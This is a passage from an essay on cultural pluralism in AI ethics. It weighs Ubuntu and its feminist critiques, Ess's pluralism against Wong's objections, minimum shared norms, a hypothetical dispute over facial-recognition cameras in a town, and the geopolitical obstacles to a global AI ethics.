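An example in which a tradition changes the conclusion would be more convincing. The essay gives two possible examples, both from 2025 work by Mensah and van Wynsberghe. One is "ethical dumping," which here means putting data extraction and digital waste sites in African countries because the rules there are weak. Suppose a company sends its old servers to a poor town with all the right permits, and the residents agree because they need the money. If dumping is wrong only when a company breaks rules or fails to get consent, this shipment is acceptable. On the Ubuntu view, it may still be wrong because the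 company has exploited people to whom it owes solidarity. Ubuntu changes the verdict here, though a Western critic of exploitation would reach the same verdict.

The other candidate is pollution. Mensah and van Wynsberghe describe environmental harm as a break in a spiritual order that links the living with ancestors, deities and future generations. On this view, a company that poisoned a river could not make amends by paying to clean up a different one. This is a bigger change, but only people who share the belief have reason to accept it, so it would be a poor basis for law in a country with many religions. *Beyond a buzzword* also criticises this work for saying little about which institutions or policies should change.

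The objection holds against much of the writing on Ubuntu and AI. Authors could avoid it by naming one decision that Ubuntu would change.

### Harmony for whom?

In a community that prizes harmony, a woman's objection to a decision can itself seem wrong. If people also earn personhood through good relationships, her neighbours may think less of her as a person. The men who usually speak for the community don't face this risk. An individual right protects her because she can use it without first persuading anyone. Odero and colleagues conceded that appeals to Ubuntu can silence people in this way.

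Mensah and van Wynsberghe make a similar criticism from within African ethics. According to Afrika Techno Policy, they argue that patriarchal readings of Ubuntu can help keep women marginalized. Their example is the AI supply chain, where mines and electronic-waste sites often displace or harm rural women who farm or care for relatives. A chief might approve a mine for the good of the community, and the women might lose their fields.

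They want to revise Ubuntu rather than abandon it. In their version, people would pay attention to power between men and women, hold one another accountable and repair the damage they do. Their revision is also the best reply to the objection, because it shows that dissent is part of the tradition. At a webinar reported in the University of Cape Town's *African Feminist Interventions in AI Ethics* (2025), Ololade Faniyi and Irene Mwendwa presented African feminist thought as a source of political ideas about AI. They rejected the usual portrayal of Africa as only a place where AI does harm.

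Ubuntu also offers ways to protect dissenters. *Ubuntu, Umuntu and Ubuntu*, another reply to Matolino and Kwindingwi, includes human dignity among these, so a woman keeps her rights even if her neighbours think she has failed at personhood, as Gyekye also held. Living near others can also protect her. Metz would place the homes in his shared compound far enough apart for privacy but near enough for neighbours to hear serious fighting and abuse.

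One might object that feminists are judging Ubuntu by an outside standard of equality, but Western traditions have also needed correction on equality. Kant denied women full citizenship, and later Kantians corrected him with his own idea that all persons have equal dignity. The feminist criticism defeats only views that make harmony the highest value or let recognised leaders speak for everyone, and Metz's theory does neither.

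### What if the traditions conflict?

Officials may consult every tradition, listen to the dissenters, and still get conflicting answers. If a pluralist then gives them a rule for choosing, the pluralist seems to be relying on that rule rather than on the traditions. Without a rule, the officials are free to pick whatever they wanted to do anyway.

Relativists accept that moral questions have no answer beyond each culture's own norms. They often hope to encourage tolerance, but relativism rules out universal norms, including "everyone should be tolerant." Metz adds that if majorities decided what was right, Matolino and Kwindingwi should have taken a poll about ubuntu instead of arguing against it.

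The philosopher Charles Ess has developed a form of ethical pluralism that tries to avoid both relativism and imposing one culture's rules on others. As Wong explains, Ess borrows Aristotle's observation that a word can have different but connected meanings. We call an apple healthy because it contributes to health, and an appetite healthy because it is a sign of health. Ess thinks norms can work the same way. Privacy may mostly protect individuals in Germany and families or groups in China and Thailand, but both practices refer to one shared norm.

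*Glocalization of bioethics* retells an example from the philosopher James Rachels in which one people ate their dead and another buried them, both out of respect. In Ess's view, people need practical wisdom to tell whether two practices express the same norm, and they acquire it by judging many cases and correcting their mistakes.

Wong thinks Ess's position is too open. Unless Ess can say which readings of a norm are legitimate, two governments could do opposite things and both claim to be protecting privacy. Ess answers that people with practical wisdom can recognise their errors, and that any doctrine can be misused. For example, armies have used just war theory to excuse the civilian deaths it is supposed to limit. Ess's answer is true, but a judge couldn't use it to decide which of two rival readings is wrong.

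Pluralists could instead give a norm a fixed meaning and let each tradition find its own reasons for it. Wong has two objections to this:

- **Moral reasons may cancel out.** Every culture contains rival schools, so one school may support a norm while another rejects it. It is possible that no norm would win everyone's support.
- **Practical reasons change the subject.** Governments may agree to protect privacy because it is good for business. But then a government that spies on its citizens has only made a bad investment, and nobody can say that it has wronged them.

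The point about practical reasons is good. The point about rival schools shows only that agreement might fail. Americans once used the same Bible to defend and to condemn slavery, but one side had the better argument. Wong would prefer to start from shared values, such as human flourishing, but people can interpret flourishing in at least as many ways as they can interpret privacy.

People can also agree on what to do without agreeing on why. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an "incompletely theorized agreement" and thinks that courts depend on it. The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor similarly argued that Buddhists and Western liberals can support the same human rights, even though they give the individual very different places in the cosmos. Such an agreement may even be more durable than one based on a single reason, because it can survive if people stop believing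 one of the reasons. But the parties may discover in a hard case that they had agreed only on the words.

Where practices don't converge, pluralists need a minimum set of shared norms that no tradition may override. The theologian Hans Küng proposed one based on human dignity, human rights, solidarity and peace. But dignity is an uncertain basis for shared norms. In *Why dignity is a troubling concept for AI ethics*, Rueda and colleagues point to its roots in Western philosophy and Christianity, and people have appealed to dignity both for and against robots that care for older people. A short list of forbidden acts would be easier to apply. The Carnegie Council essay's core prohibitions on arbitrary killing, slavery and genocide have the widest support, but they cover very few uses of AI. The UNESCO Recommendation's bans on mass surveillance and social scoring are more useful.

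A minimum rules out some options without ranking the rest. Human rights have the same limit. United Nations University's *Human Rights and AI Ethics* notes that when two rights conflict, people have to turn to moral and political philosophy anyway. People who consult only Western ethics face the same problem, since utilitarians and Kantians disagree too. Democracies settle many moral disagreements through votes and courts without first deciding which theory is true.

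### The elders' cameras

A town of 6,000 people loses about four cattle or market goods a month to thieves. Its twelve elders discuss the problem until they all agree to buy cameras with facial recognition. They will put some in the market and one outside the prayer house of a religious minority, where they think the thieves meet. The minority has 500 members, none of them an elder, and objects that the elders will know who comes to pray.

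A relativist would tell the town to follow its culture's norms. If that means the culture of the whole town, the elders are right by definition and the minority is mistaken. If the minority has its own culture, the minority is right too. Relativists can't say which group's norms apply, which is what the two sides disagree about.

A human rights lawyer would ask whether the cameras are necessary and proportionate. The one at the prayer house almost certainly fails that test, because it records 500 people's worship to catch a few thieves. The market cameras are harder to judge, since stallholders have a right to their property and shoppers have a right to privacy. The answer will depend on facts such as the error rate. If the cameras scan 2,000 faces a day and wrongly match one in 1,000 with a known thief, they will accuse about 60 innocent people a month, or 15 for every theft.

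Either side could appeal to Ess's pluralism. The elders might say that their people understand privacy as protection from outsiders, and that the recordings will never leave the town. The minority could answer that it is also a group, so group privacy protects its prayer house from the elders.

A pluralist who accepts a minimum would forbid the prayer-house camera and send the rest of the plan back for discussion. The minority would have a good argument from the elders' own tradition, because the elders claim to decide by consensus but have consulted only one another. If the minority took part, the town might agree on market cameras without facial recognition. It could delete the recordings after a week and allow them to be opened only if a theft had been reported and a member of each group was present. The elders could accept this to restore harmony, and the minority to protect itself from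 the elders.

| Approach | Advice | What it leaves unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Relativism | Follow the culture's own norms | Whose norms count as the culture's |
| Human rights | Drop the prayer-house camera, and test whether the others are necessary and proportionate | How to weigh property against privacy in the market |
| Ess's pluralism | Look for a shared norm behind both sides' views of privacy | Which reading of the norm is legitimate |
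| Pluralism with a minimum | Drop the prayer-house camera, then negotiate the rest with the minority present | What to do if the talks fail |

The talks may well fail. If everyone must agree, a single member of the minority can block any camera and the thefts will continue. If a majority is enough, the elders will win every time. A reasonable compromise is to let the majority decide about the market and let the minority appeal to a court outside the town. A community council that governs its members' data would need a similar appeal.

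### When governments don't want to talk

Unlike the town, the United States and China have no court that could make them accept a compromise. Coeckelbergh thinks the main obstacles to a global AI ethics may be political, not cultural. Pluralism requires people to be open and to accept that they are vulnerable, whereas nationalists want secure borders and control over their own data and algorithms. Governments also use ethics against one another. American and European officials talk about human rights when they compete with China, whose government emphasises social stability and rejects Western approaches. War destroys any remaining trust. Governments are also free to ignore philosophers' comparisons of Kant and Confucius, however good they are.

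Coeckelbergh's moral reply, one of two he offers, is that AI will do harm everywhere without some global ethics. He recommends starting with non-binding agreements, paying for poorer countries to take part and teaching people the skills for dialogue. He admits that this is unlikely to work on politicians who are unmoved by moral concerns.

Coeckelbergh offers a practical argument taken from the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes. Hobbes held that life without a common authority is a war that everyone loses, so even selfish parties should accept some rules. States could likewise agree on a few minimal norms for AI simply to survive. Coeckelbergh also cites Sætra, who extends Hobbes's reasoning to argue for world government.

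This would answer a nationalist, but it does little for pluralism. Hobbes assumed that people are roughly equal because even the weakest can kill the strongest by plotting or finding allies. Countries are not equal in AI. A country with no advanced developers can hardly threaten the United States, which therefore has little reason to bargain with it. A contract of this kind could leave out most of the peoples whose traditions pluralists want to include. Mathias Risse, a philosopher at Harvard, describes countries outside the three major AI blocs as facing a trilemma in which every choice of alignment has real drawbacks. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* proposes a UN institution in which regional views would shape global rules, but powerful states would have to allow this.

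Scholars can reduce some of the mistrust between governments, because part of it comes from misunderstanding. China's 2017 AI plan spoke of becoming "a primary" centre of AI innovation by 2030. Some English versions turned this into "the world's primary" centre, and Eric Schmidt, the former chairman of Google's parent company, told an audience that China planned to dominate the industry. Experts from different countries can also get governments to discuss a subject. Their campaigns helped start talks on autonomous weapons under a United Nations convention, though by 2018 only 28 countries supported a ban.

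Coeckelbergh's objection succeeds against anyone who expects dialogue between traditions to produce a strong treaty soon, but it is much weaker against a hospital, parliament or standards committee that wants to draw on several traditions in its own decisions.

### Which kinds of pluralism survive?

Pluralists who let every culture judge its own practices are effectively relativists, and they have no answer to Wong's objection or to the people in the prayer house. Ess's version of pluralism is better. It is a good way to understand why other people's rules differ from one's own, but it can't settle a dispute unless someone adds a minimum standard that limits the possible interpretations.

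Supporters of drawing on many traditions could answer most of the objections if they attributed each view to particular thinkers, set minimum protections for individuals, guaranteed dissenters a hearing and said which decisions the approach would change. They would still have no formula for ranking the options that those protections allow, so people would have to settle some conflicts by voting.
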